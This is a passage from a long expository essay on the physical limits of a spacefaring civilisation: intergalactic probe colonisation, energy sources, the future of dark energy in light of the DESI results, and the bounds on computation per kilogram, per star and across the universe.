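Launching one fusion probe would take 9 × 10^20 joules, roughly what humanity now uses in a year and a half. To power 1.5 billion launches, Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots would start with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine material for more. If processing each batch took five years, exponential growth would let them finish in 31 years. The calculation assumes that the collectors capture a third of the Sun's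 energy and that the launchers waste half of what they receive.

Dust is the main danger on the way. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing 1.5 × 10^-12 kilograms strikes with the energy of a grenade. To expect one survivor, the civilisation must launch

R = e^(dAρ)

probes at each galaxy, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest targets dAρ is about 3.4, which makes R about 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg round it up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be 34 and each of those galaxies would need some 7 × 10^14 probes. They think that so much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group at all, but their own formula is less severe. It would require only about fourteen probes for a galaxy a billion light years away.

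### Known physics and assumed engineering

The reachable distance follows from the measured expansion of the universe if dark energy stays constant. The rocket equation, the energy of a moving probe and the output of the Sun are also well established. Small objects can assemble large ones, as seeds do. But nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams and restarts after billions of years in the cold.

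Armstrong and Sandberg name the dust and the efficiency of the rockets as their weakest assumptions. They suppose that a fission rocket can use 90 percent of the energy in its uranium. If it used only half of that, its starting mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 9,500. The reactor would also stop working near the end of the journey, because uranium-235 needs nearly a kilogram to sustain a chain reaction even in the best arrangement. When the probe had burned down to one kilogram, it would still be moving at about 14 percent of the speed of light. A three-kilogram replicator might avoid this, but all the launches would then need two days of sunlight instead of half an hour.

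The estimate for dust assumes that each probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. That is reasonable for a probe of a few kilograms, but 35 tonnes of uranium with that cross-section would be 18 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would hit many more grains, so it would need a shield or the ability to survive repeated impacts.

The launcher would also be enormous. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated a probe to half the speed of light at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 14 million kilometres long, or 36 times the distance to the Moon. Lasers could push the probes without a barrel, but nobody has pushed even a gram to such a speed.

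Even with 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take between 750 and 11,400 years of sunlight, a very short time in the history of a galaxy. Worse dust or less effective brakes could reduce the reach much more, because the calculation depends exponentially on both.

If the scheme did work, it would leave little time for values to drift, because probes would fly straight from one star to distant galaxies, and two or three generations of replicators would reach every accessible star. Selection for the fastest colonists, which Hanson expected in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, needs many generations of settlers. The scheme also makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens, since probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have arrived here from any of 2.6 million galaxies.

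### Bringing the stars home

A civilisation might prefer to gather its resources in one place. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes that it could surround distant stars with collectors and use the stars' light to propel them towards the Local Group before the expansion of the universe put them out of reach. Once the stars were gravitationally bound to the Local Group, the expansion would no longer pull them away.

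If all the light of a star like the Sun were used to propel it, it would reach 1.2 percent of the speed of light in a billion years. The heaviest stars would burn out on the way, and the lightest would give off too little light to overcome the expansion of the universe, so Hooper finds that stars of 0.2 to 1 solar mass are the best targets. With a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could collect them from up to about 160 million light years away. He estimates that 30 billion years from now it would have several thousand times as much starlight as the Local Group alone would provide.

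Mirrors that sent a star's light in one direction would bring the star to only 0.007 percent of the speed of light in a billion years. To go faster, the star must throw matter backwards, and Hooper does not explain how a civilization would make it do this. He assumes that nearly all the star's energy goes into its own motion, but the discarded matter must carry some of that energy away. A star that pushed against an equal mass would keep only half the energy.

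The region Hooper considers contains only about a millionth of the reachable volume, so a civilisation that spread out could use far more matter in total, but in separate places that would eventually lose all contact with each other. Moving to a large cluster would be an easier way to have a lot of matter in one place. Gravity already holds about 1,000 galaxies together in the Virgo cluster, some 50 million light years away.

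### What could serve as fuel

Matter contains mc² of energy, or 9 × 10^16 joules per kilogram, but most ways of using it release very little.

| Process | Share of mass released | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.09% | 8 × 10^13 |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 6 × 10^14 |
| Accretion onto a black hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 5 × 10^15 |
| Accretion onto a rapidly spinning black hole | up to about 32% | 3 × 10^16 |
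| Evaporation of a black hole | up to 100% | 9 × 10^16 |

Four hydrogen nuclei weigh 0.7 percent more than the helium nucleus they form, and fusion releases the difference as energy. Stars release only part of this energy because most never fuse all their hydrogen. Ord estimates that they will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light.

Accretion releases energy without any nuclear reaction. Friction heats the gas spiralling towards a black hole, and the hot gas shines. Around a hole that does not spin, the last stable orbit lies at three times the hole's radius. Matter there has given up 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7 percent, of its original energy. A spinning hole has stable orbits closer in, where matter gives up more. The 32 percent figure is for a hole with about the fastest spin it is likely to gain by swallowing gas.

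Black holes eventually emit all their mass as Hawking radiation, although some of it consists of particles that are very hard to capture. A black hole with the mass of a star can't yet serve as a source of energy this way, because it is colder than the cosmic background radiation and absorbs more than it emits. A black hole of a billion kilograms would emit more than 10^14 watts, several times what humanity uses, but it would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton. Nobody knows how to make such a black hole or push matter into it.

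Antimatter also releases all its mass as energy when it meets ordinary matter. But it is a way of storing energy rather than a source, because a civilisation would have to use at least as much energy to make it as it releases.

The amount of fuel depends on which kinds of matter and energy are counted. The reachable region contains around 10^53 kilograms of mass and energy, but 69 percent of that is dark energy, which nobody knows how to tap. Dark matter and thin gas between the galaxies account for 98 percent of the rest. This leaves roughly 10^51 kilograms in stars, planets and the denser gas, which could yield up to 6 × 10^65 joules by fusion or 9 × 10^67 joules if black holes turned all of it into radiation.

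Those totals exclude dark matter, which has no nuclei to fuse and experiences almost no friction, so it would fall into a black hole without heating up. It would still add to the hole's mass, which the hole would later emit as radiation. There is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, but an estimate that includes it assumes that a civilisation can both collect it and wait for black holes to evaporate.

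### How long would matter last?

Galaxies will stop making stars within about 10^14 years, but a civilisation could keep going after that by taking large stars apart early, storing their hydrogen and fusing it slowly. It could also drop dead stars into black holes, which would release at least eight times as much energy per kilogram as fusing hydrogen. It would have to collect the dead stars within about 10^19 years, before chance encounters threw most of them out of the galaxy. In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin describe what happens to stars if nobody intervenes, so a civilisation that managed its stars would not be bound by their dates.

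Proton decay would limit how long anything made of ordinary matter could last. Several theories that try to unify the forces of nature predict that protons are unstable. At the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, physicists watch about 7.5 × 10^33 protons in an underground tank of water. If protons lasted 10^33 years on average, about seven would decay each year. The physicists have found no convincing case of decay, and they put the average lifetime above about 2 × 10^34 years for the kind of decay they can recognise best.

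If the proton lifetime is 10^37 years, a one-kilogram computer loses a proton or neutron about once in 17 billion years. Its owners could easily repair the damage while they had spare matter, but that matter decays too, and after ten lifetimes only one part in 22,000 remains. Nothing solid would then be left to collect the light of large black holes, most of which would hardly have begun to evaporate. The energy in those holes is available only if protons are stable, or if somebody can build machines from electrons and other particles that survive.

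Empty space might not last either. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it dropped to a lower state somewhere, a bubble of altered space would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy all the matter in its path without warning. Standard calculations put the expected wait at far longer than the era of stars, but they are very sensitive to the two measured masses and assume that no undiscovered particles affect the result. Distance would offer some protection, because after 150 billion years a bubble that began in one group of galaxies could never reach another.

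If matter lasts, black holes are the final large store of energy, and their lifetime rises with the cube of their mass. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), doubt that any material life could last forever, but think the death of stars and the possible decay of matter are more pressing limits.

### Is dark energy changing?

All these distances and dates assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent measurements have cast some doubt on this. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to reconstruct how fast space has expanded. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light years apart, on today's scale, than a little nearer or farther. Astronomers use that distance as a ruler, measuring how large it looks at different times in the past.

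*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) presented the distances from DESI's second data release and their implications for cosmology. According to *An updated constraint on the Effective Field Theory of Dark Energy* (2025), the release covers three years of observations and about 70 percent of the survey's planned work under dark skies. *Precision Constraints on New Dark Energy Parametrization from DESI BAO DR2* still relied on that release in March 2026. The light in these measurements left its galaxies between about 3 and 11 billion years ago.

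Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is constant and all lengths grow by a factor a, the density changes in proportion to

a^(−3(1+w)).

When w is −1, the exponent is zero and the density never changes. If w were −0.75, the density would fall by about 40 percent each time lengths doubled.

DESI's distances alone fit constant dark energy well enough, but they conflict with it when combined with other data. Together with data from the cosmic microwave background, they favor changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma, which means that if dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy this large about once in 500 tries. When the DESI team also included distances to exploding stars, the result was between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues it used. Physicists usually require 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before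 they announce a discovery.

The highest figure relied on a catalogue of exploding stars from the Dark Energy Survey. When the survey's researchers later recalibrated the data, the preference fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. A small error in comparing near and distant explosions can look like a change in dark energy, so critics suspect that other errors remain. But the preference does not disappear when cosmologists leave out the exploding stars.

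Even if the effect is real, dark energy might not be weakening by itself. *Dark Degeneracy in DESI DR2* (2025) considers whether it might instead be interacting with dark matter. There is also a difficulty in predicting the future from these data. Most analyses assume that w changes steadily with the scale of space:

w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a).

A typical fit, with w₀ ≈ −0.75 and w_a ≈ −0.86, describes the past reasonably well. But by the time distances in the universe have doubled, the same formula makes w positive, so dark energy thins out faster than matter. Cosmologists didn't choose the formula for its accuracy in the future, and other formulas that fit the same data equally well lead to very different endings.

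### If dark energy is not constant

A modest weakening of dark energy would change little. If w settled anywhere between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would keep accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies would ever be reachable. If dark energy faded away, or w rose above −1/3, there would be no horizon and a probe could eventually reach any galaxy. With constant w above −1, the distances between galaxies grow in proportion to t^(2/(3(1+w))). Light can cover an unlimited comoving distance (distance with the expansion factored out) if that exponent is 1 or less, which requires w to be at least −1/3.

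Unlimited reach might not bring unlimited resources. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed before the probes reach it, and that other civilisations would probably have claimed distant regions first. But the lack of a horizon might allow something like the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal for endless thought on a finite store of energy.

A value below −1 would be much worse. The density of dark energy would rise as space expanded, until it tore apart clusters, galaxies, planets and finally atoms. Cosmologists call this the Big Rip. If w stays constant, it arrives after roughly

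t ≈ 2 / (3|1 + w|H₀√Ω),

where H₀ is today's expansion rate and Ω is dark energy's present share of the total density. With w at −1.1, that is about 115 billion years from now. Most stars would still have hydrogen to burn, and no large black hole would have lost any noticeable mass through evaporation. The DESI fits make a rip look less likely, since they put w above −1 today, although they also suggest that it was below −1 in the past.

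The universe could also collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) models dark energy as having two parts: a very light field, called an axion, and a negative cosmological constant. In this model, the expansion of the universe kept the field's value nearly fixed for most of history, and the field's energy outweighed the negative constant. The field has now begun to change and lose that energy. In the best fit, expansion stops about 11 billion years from now, when cosmic distances are 1.69 times what they are today. Space then contracts to a Big Crunch when the universe is 33.3 billion years old, a little under 20 billion years from now.

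The evidence does not support so precise a date for the crunch. Luu and colleagues fit a negative cosmological constant to results from the Dark Energy Survey, but they find that a wide range of values fits the data nearly as well, including zero, which would mean no crunch. They cite the 4.2 sigma figure that the survey's researchers have since revised downwards, and they say that the measurements need checking.

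A crunch would reduce the time available far more than the reachable distance. With the best-fit values, light leaving today could reach places that are now roughly 14 billion light years away before the crunch, compared with 16.5 billion if dark energy is constant. But a civilisation would have 20 billion years to use what it found, instead of the 10^14 years for which stars would otherwise shine. It would have to get its energy quickly, through accretion and fusion, because small stars burn and black holes evaporate too slowly.

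The physicist Frank Tipler thought that such a civilisation might even benefit from the collapse of the universe. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes his argument that it could steer the collapse and draw enough energy from it to experience an endless life in a finite time. The civilisation would first have to settle the whole universe, but in the crunch that Luu and colleagues predict, even light from Earth could not get that far unless the universe were much smaller than most cosmologists believe.

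## How much computing can a kilogram or a joule do?

The reachable galaxies hold roughly 10^51 kilograms of matter in stars, planets and dense gas. The amount of computing this matter could do depends on limits on speed, memory and heat. The energy inside a computer limits its speed. Its energy and size together limit its memory, and the temperature of its surroundings sets the minimum energy it must release as heat to erase a bit. A machine can be close to one of these limits and very far from the others.

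### Speed

A quantum system can change observably only if it combines at least two energies. In the system's mathematical description, each energy has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, E/h times per second, where E is the energy and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A single phase has no measurable effect because there is nothing to compare it with. When the system combines different energies, their phases turn at different rates and get out of step, which has measurable effects.

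Suppose a system combines zero energy and an energy of 2E in equal parts, so that its average energy is E. One hand stands still while the other makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, the parts that used to reinforce each other cancel, and the system has reached a state that a measurement can always tell apart from the original. Half a turn takes a time of

t = h/4E.

Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, a bit that works this way can flip at most 4E/h, or equivalently 2E/(πħ), times per second.

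Older results had limited the speed only by the spread of a system's energies. That left a loophole, because a system with a low average energy can have an enormous spread if a small part of it has a very high energy. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed it. They compared the state at time t with the original by means of the overlap

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ),

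where pₙ is the share of the state that has energy Eₙ. The two states are completely distinct only when S is zero. For every positive x, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). If x is Eₙt/ħ, averaging this inequality over all the energies shows that S cannot reach zero until 4Et/h is at least 1. A small high-energy part turns quickly, but it is too small to cancel the rest.

A computer changes state fastest when it flips back and forth between two states, which it can do at most 4E/h times per second, where E is its energy and h is Planck's constant. Margolus and Levitin showed that a computer passing through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, at 2E/h, so each added joule allows at most 3 × 10^33 more new states per second. A kilogram has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 flips or 2.7 × 10^50 new states per second. Dividing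 the energy among a thousand processors doesn't change the total, because each has a thousandth of the energy and runs a thousand times more slowly.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. His formula, mc²/h, gives 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure for flips. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the energy-time uncertainty relation. Bremermann was also calculating the energy needed to send a bit, which is a different question from how fast a system can change.

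The Margolus–Levitin limit concerns the energy a computer contains, which it need not use up. A joule could stay in a machine for a billion years and contribute to its speed the whole time. The machine needs more energy only to replace what it turns into heat.

### Memory

A memory of ten bits needs 2^10, or 1,024, distinguishable states. Entropy counts the same states on a different scale, so the greatest number of bits that an object can store is its greatest possible entropy divided by k_B ln 2. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that an object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can store at most

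I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. Size matters because a pattern has to fit inside the machine. A particle of light whose wave just fits within R has an energy of about ħc/R, so a larger machine can use longer waves that need less energy. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Ordinary matter cannot come close to this, because only a few patterns of such long waves fit inside the sphere. To store more, the machine must use shorter waves, which need more energy per bit. A black hole of mass M reaches the bound. Its radius is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, and its energy is Mc². Putting these into Bekenstein's formula gives 4πGM²k_B/ħc, which is exactly the black hole's entropy. A black hole's heat radiation also has wavelengths comparable to the hole's size, which suggests that it stores each bit with about the least energy that its size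 allows, though nobody knows in detail what those bits are.

Bekenstein reasoned that if someone lowered an object with too much entropy into a black hole, the hole's entropy would grow by less than the object had contained. Total entropy would then fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Black holes also limit how much memory fits in a given space, however much energy one adds. A one-litre sphere could hold at most 7 × 10^67 bits, and at that point it would have collapsed into a black hole with seven times the Earth's mass.

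### Reversible computing and the cost of errors

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing information. It can use the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which the gate leaves unchanged. Applying the gate again restores all three bits.

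A computer that keeps every input soon fills its memory with intermediate results. Bennett's solution was to finish the calculation, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run every step backwards until the working memory is blank again. For a calculation with 10^12 steps and a 1,000-bit answer, the reversible machine takes about twice as many steps, but it has to erase only the answer, once it is no longer needed. A machine that erased one bit at every step would give off at least a billion times as much heat.

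Lloyd describes each step as taking energy from a store, such as a battery, and returning it afterwards. Real circuits return only part of that energy, and they lose more when they run faster, so a reversible computer has to run slowly to save energy. It also needs extra memory for its intermediate results.

Even a slow reversible computer makes errors, because stray heat or radiation sometimes flips a bit. To correct an error, the computer must identify the wrong bit and store that information in memory, which it must later erase. Lloyd calculates that removing each wrong bit takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings.

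The heat from correcting errors can be small compared with the heat that reversible computing avoids. Lloyd considers a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each of 10^25 atomic nuclei stores a bit and can flip about 10^15 times per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10^19 watts, about 1.5 million times the power humanity uses. If the operations were reversible and one in 10^15 went wrong, Lloyd's rule would give 29,000 watts. That figure is too low because the machine must also record where each error happened. At this error rate, each record takes about fifty bits, which raises the heat to 1.5 million watts. In space, a one-litre cube at room temperature radiates only 28 watts, so the machine would still have to run far more slowly or make far fewer errors.

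### The "ultimate laptop"

In his 2000 paper, Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. To run at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, it must use all its energy for computing, but in ordinary matter nearly all of that energy is locked up in the mass of the particles. Lloyd therefore treated the laptop as a litre of pure light. The energy of hot light in a volume V is

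E = π²V(k_B T)⁴ / (15ħ³c³),

and setting E to 9 × 10^16 joules gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 K, about forty times that of the Sun's core. Light at that temperature has an entropy of 4E/3T, which is enough for 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Each bit can flip more than 10^19 times per second. A signal takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, and a bit could flip nearly ten billion times before it arrived. Most of the laptop's work would therefore have to consist of separate calculations done side by side.

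Nobody could build this computer. The only known ways to turn a whole kilogram of matter into radiation are to combine it with antimatter or feed it to an evaporating black hole. The radiation would have as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT, and it would press on the computer's walls with a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. The operator would also have to control every particle exactly, in what would look from outside like a nuclear explosion.

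The laptop would also be impossible to cool. Errors would arise throughout its volume, but the heat from correcting them could leave only through its surface. Lloyd estimated that it would overheat unless fewer than about one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and all its energy would have to be replaced every quarter of a nanosecond.

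Compressing the laptop would shorten the delay between its parts but reduce its memory. If compressed far enough, it would become a black hole, in which flipping a bit takes about as long as sending a signal around the hole. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after performing about 10^32 operations. Its user would have to encode the problem in the matter that formed the hole and read the answer from the radiation. This might work if black holes release the information that falls into them, as many physicists now believe, but nobody has the theory of quantum gravity that would show how to program one.

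| Computer weighing one kilogram | Size | Reversible operations per second | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary atoms, one bit each | About a litre | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| Ultimate laptop | One litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| Black hole | Radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 |

The computer made of atoms is the only one that resembles anything engineers have built. Experimenters can already store one bit in a single atom, but they have done so with only small numbers of atoms. Even at 10^12 bits per second, a single channel would need more than 300,000 years to read the computer's whole memory once.

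### How far today's chips are from the limits

A fast logic gate in a 2023 chip used about 6.5 × 10^-16 joules each time it switched, according to the industry roadmap cited by Gurses (2026) in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. That energy is 5.4 orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit at room temperature. Gurses also counts the fuel and other primary energy that power stations use, about 2.3 joules for each joule of electricity delivered, which raises the gap to 5.7 orders of magnitude. Published figures for a single switch vary about a hundredfold, depending on how much of the surrounding wiring they include.

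Whole computers use more energy per bit than single gates do. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list through 2025, uses about as much energy for each bit of its results as 400 gates use to switch once. It produces 1.2 × 10^20 bits of results per second, which is more than thirty orders of magnitude below the Margolus–Levitin speed limit for a single kilogram. Chips are much closer to the limit on heat, so heat will likely constrain engineers long before the speed limit does.

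Between 1950 and 2023, the energy needed to switch a gate fell by 11.7 orders of magnitude, about twice the remaining gap to Landauer's limit. Gurses attributes roughly five of those orders to smaller transistors. Progress has since slowed, and the roadmap projects that the energy will halve by 2033. At one halving per decade, gates would take about 180 years to reach the limit.

Some systems already come closer to Landauer's limit. A ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, uses about 32 times the limit for each bit of genetic instruction it carries out. Reversible superconducting circuits at 4.2 K have used about half of the room-temperature limit per switching element, but refrigeration raises the total to between 30 and 30,000 times the limit.

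The basic steps of a quantum computer are reversible, but correcting its errors can still take a lot of energy in practice. Google's Willow chip measures and resets 48 of its quantum bits every 1.1 microseconds to keep errors under control. Gurses assumes that Willow draws 26,000 watts, an estimate for its predecessor's equipment. That works out to 6 × 10^-4 joules per reset, about 2 × 10^17 times Landauer's limit.

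### Running a computer on a star

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors that captures most or all of a star's light. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates that such a swarm could erase at most

r = (4/3) × L/(k_B T ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

bits per second, where L is the star's power, T is the temperature at which the swarm gives off its waste heat, and T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The last factor appears because starlight already carries some entropy, which the swarm must also get rid of. The factor of 4/3 appears because light carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a large object at temperature T.

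For the Sun and a swarm at 300 K, the formula gives 1.7 × 10^47 bit erasures per second. With today's gates, the same sunlight would power only about 6 × 10^41 switching events per second. A colder swarm could erase more bits with the same light, but it would need a much larger surface to give off the heat. The masses in the table assume a layer one centimetre thick. According to Wright, such a layer at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have about the mass of the Earth.

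| Temperature of swarm | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Mass, in Earths | Erasures per second | Time for a signal to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.02 | 4.4 × 10^46 | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 3 | 1.7 × 10^47 | 29 minutes |
| 30 K | 172 | 30,000 | 1.8 × 10^48 | 2 days |

Cooling the swarm from 300 K to 30 K yields ten times as many erasures but takes ten thousand times as much material, about a tenth of the Sun's mass. A civilisation with little material should therefore build a hot swarm close to the star. A square metre of panel at 1,000 K can erase about 32 times as many bits per second as one at 300 K, because it receives much more light. Wright concludes that the best use of mass is generally a very small, hot swarm, with its temperature depending on what its materials can survive. This assumes that material is scarcer than starlight. A civilisation that had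 stored its fuel and could burn it slowly would care more about erasures per joule, and so would prefer to compute at low temperatures.

Robert Bradbury proposed a "Matrioshka brain", in which nested shells surround a star and each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that the inner shells add nothing if the computers work at Landauer's limit. An inner and an outer shell together can erase exactly as many bits as the outer shell could alone, because the total depends only on how much entropy the light gains between the star and the outermost surface. Nested shells might still help computers as wasteful as today's, whose energy use per operation hardly depends on temperature.

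A giant black hole swallowing gas quickly can supply far more power than a star. One with a million times the Sun's mass can emit about 10^37 watts, enough for roughly 6 × 10^57 bit erasures per second at 300 K. But if a tenth of the mass it swallowed became light, it would need to swallow the mass of the Sun about every 45 years. Curtis and colleagues suggest that a machine civilisation might feed the hole by steering nearby stars into it.

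### One mind or many

At 300 K, the swarm around such a black hole would have a radius of about one parsec, or 3.3 light years. A message would take six and a half years to cross it. Participants in the Dyson Minds workshop thought this delay could matter more than the available power in determining whether the swarm would be a single mind or a loose federation.

Suppose that a decision by the whole system requires a hundred signals to cross it, each depending on the one before. In a human brain, where the fastest signals cross in about a millisecond, this takes about a tenth of a second. It takes about two days in a 300 K swarm around the Sun and about 650 years in the swarm around the black hole. The black hole swarm could still make about 1.5 million such decisions in a billion years. But a signal crosses a room in about 20 billionths of a second, so a room-sized cluster of processors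 could make up to about 10^16 decisions while that whole swarm made one, and the other clusters would have no information about most of them.

Curtis and colleagues therefore expect any very large mind to work in layers. Small groups of machines would do most of the thinking and share only their conclusions, while slower processes across the swarm would set the groups' long-term goals. The report compares this to software in which many specialised programs work separately and only occasionally exchange results. Compact centres, powered by energy beamed from the rest of the swarm, could handle work that needs many quick steps in sequence.

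The machines could also send data by spacecraft. Curtis and colleagues estimate that a spacecraft in a 30,000-year orbit would deliver about 10^21 bytes as quickly as a radio link carrying a few billion bits per second. Stored at the density of DNA, that much data would weigh about ten grams. But a single link at that rate is fairly slow, and thousands of laser links would send the same data in a few years or decades. With either method, the speed of light limits how soon a reply can arrive.

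Delay alone does not set a maximum size for a mind. Some participants thought that a mind could grow without limit if its organisation adapted to the delays, as a company can have one policy even though its offices rarely talk to each other. It would then remain one mind if its parts kept the same goals between messages. Otherwise, the swarm would be more like an ecosystem, in which separate minds cooperate on some things and compete over others. Machines would still do most of the thinking, but no single set of goals would determine how the swarm used its power.

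## How many operations does the universe allow in total?

Published estimates range from about 10^80 to about 5 × 10^122 operations. Most of the gap comes from temperature, because erasing a bit takes about 10^32 times less energy at the horizon temperature than at room temperature. The estimates also assume different amounts of fuel, and some count every physical change as an operation while others count only bit erasures.

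### Operations since the Big Bang

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how many elementary steps all the matter in the observable universe could have performed so far. He used the Margolus–Levitin limit, by which a system of energy E can change state at most 2E/(πħ) times per second. If the universe has an age t, light has had time to cross a region with a volume of roughly (ct)³. With an average density of matter ρ, that region contains an energy of ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the number of steps per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

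N ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

A density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years give about 10^120 operations.

The formula becomes simpler because the density of the universe is close to 1/(Gt²), where G is the gravitational constant. Putting this in gives

N ≈ (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, √(Għ/c⁵), or 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. With today's age of 13.8 billion years, this version comes to 6 × 10^121. The two answers differ because Lloyd leaves out numerical factors such as 2π, so his total could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. The earliest moments hardly affect it. He estimates that inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion that many cosmologists think began the universe's history, allowed only about 10^20 operations, give or take twelve orders of magnitude.

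Lloyd also estimated that all the matter in the universe could store about 10^90 bits if it were turned into radiation. If gravity can store information too, the limit rises to about 10^120 bits, but nobody has the quantum theory of gravity needed to confirm this.

Lloyd interprets these numbers in three ways. They are upper limits on what any computer could have done by now. They are also the least memory and the fewest steps a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe. The third interpretation, which Lloyd admits is more controversial, treats the universe as a computer and the numbers as the size of its calculation. On this view, an operation happens whenever a piece of matter changes as much as a quantum computer's memory does in one logical step. Most of the known energy is in the masses of protons and neutrons, so nearly all the operations are particles moving and colliding.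 In Lloyd's words, the universe is "'computing' its own dynamical evolution". By comparison, he estimated that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations.

Lloyd's total is a poor guide to how much a civilisation could calculate, because it includes the motion of every atom in every star and leaves out the energy needed to erase information.

### Computing with starlight

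Bostrom was much more cautious in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints, he estimates that probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars. A Dyson sphere around a Sun-like star would collect about 10^26 watts. He assumes that molecular machines working close to Landauer's limit could use this power to perform 10^47 irreversible operations per second. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, or 30 billion years. Multiplying the number of stars by the rate and the time gives about 10^85 operations.

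Bostrom presents this as a lower bound. A civilisation could perform more operations if it computed reversibly, waited for the universe to cool, or found other fuel, such as dark matter.

Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, assumes twice as many stars but only 10^42 operations per second around each. If those stars also shone for 10^18 seconds, the total would be 4 × 10^80, which is 25,000 times smaller than Bostrom's rounded figure. The total is smaller because each operation uses more energy. At 10^42 operations per second from 10^26 watts, each takes 10^-16 joules, only about six times less than a fast logic gate in a 2023 chip uses. According to Gurses, Robert Bradbury used the same figure for his Matrioshka brain, based on a design for a mechanical computer with molecule-sized parts. Bostrom's machines use 10^-21 joules per operation, which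 is Landauer's limit at about 100 K.

### How much energy could one observer collect?

Starlight is a small part of the energy in matter, and the universe will eventually be far colder than 100 K. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculated what would happen if a civilisation turned matter completely into energy, gathered as much of that energy as possible in one place, and used it at the lowest temperature space can reach.

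They simplify by assuming that the universe expands exponentially from today onwards, at today's rate H. The event horizon is then c/H away, or about 14 billion light years. Let x be an object's present distance divided by c/H, so that an object 3.5 billion light years away has x = 0.25.

Self-copying collectors leave home at almost the speed of light. By the time they reach an object at x, space has stretched by a factor of 1/(1 − x), which is 1.33 in the example. The collectors build machines that turn the object's matter into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once. The machines beam the radiation home. Sending the matter itself would be less efficient, because the expansion of space would keep slowing it down, so the machines would have to keep pushing it.

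Expansion weakens the beam as well, by stretching its waves. When the radiation gets home, space has stretched by 1/(1 − 2x) since the collectors set out, which is a factor of 2 in the example. The fraction of the energy that arrives is the ratio of the two stretches:

(1 − 2x)/(1 − x).

Two thirds of the energy arrives from an object at x = 0.25, one third from x = 0.4, and none from x = 0.5. Collectors can therefore send energy home only from within half the distance to the horizon, a region that contains an eighth of the volume. Krauss and Starkman calculate that losses within this region reduce the energy by another factor of eight on average. Only 1/64 of the matter energy inside the horizon then arrives, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, which is equivalent to converting 2 × 10^20 Suns completely into energy.

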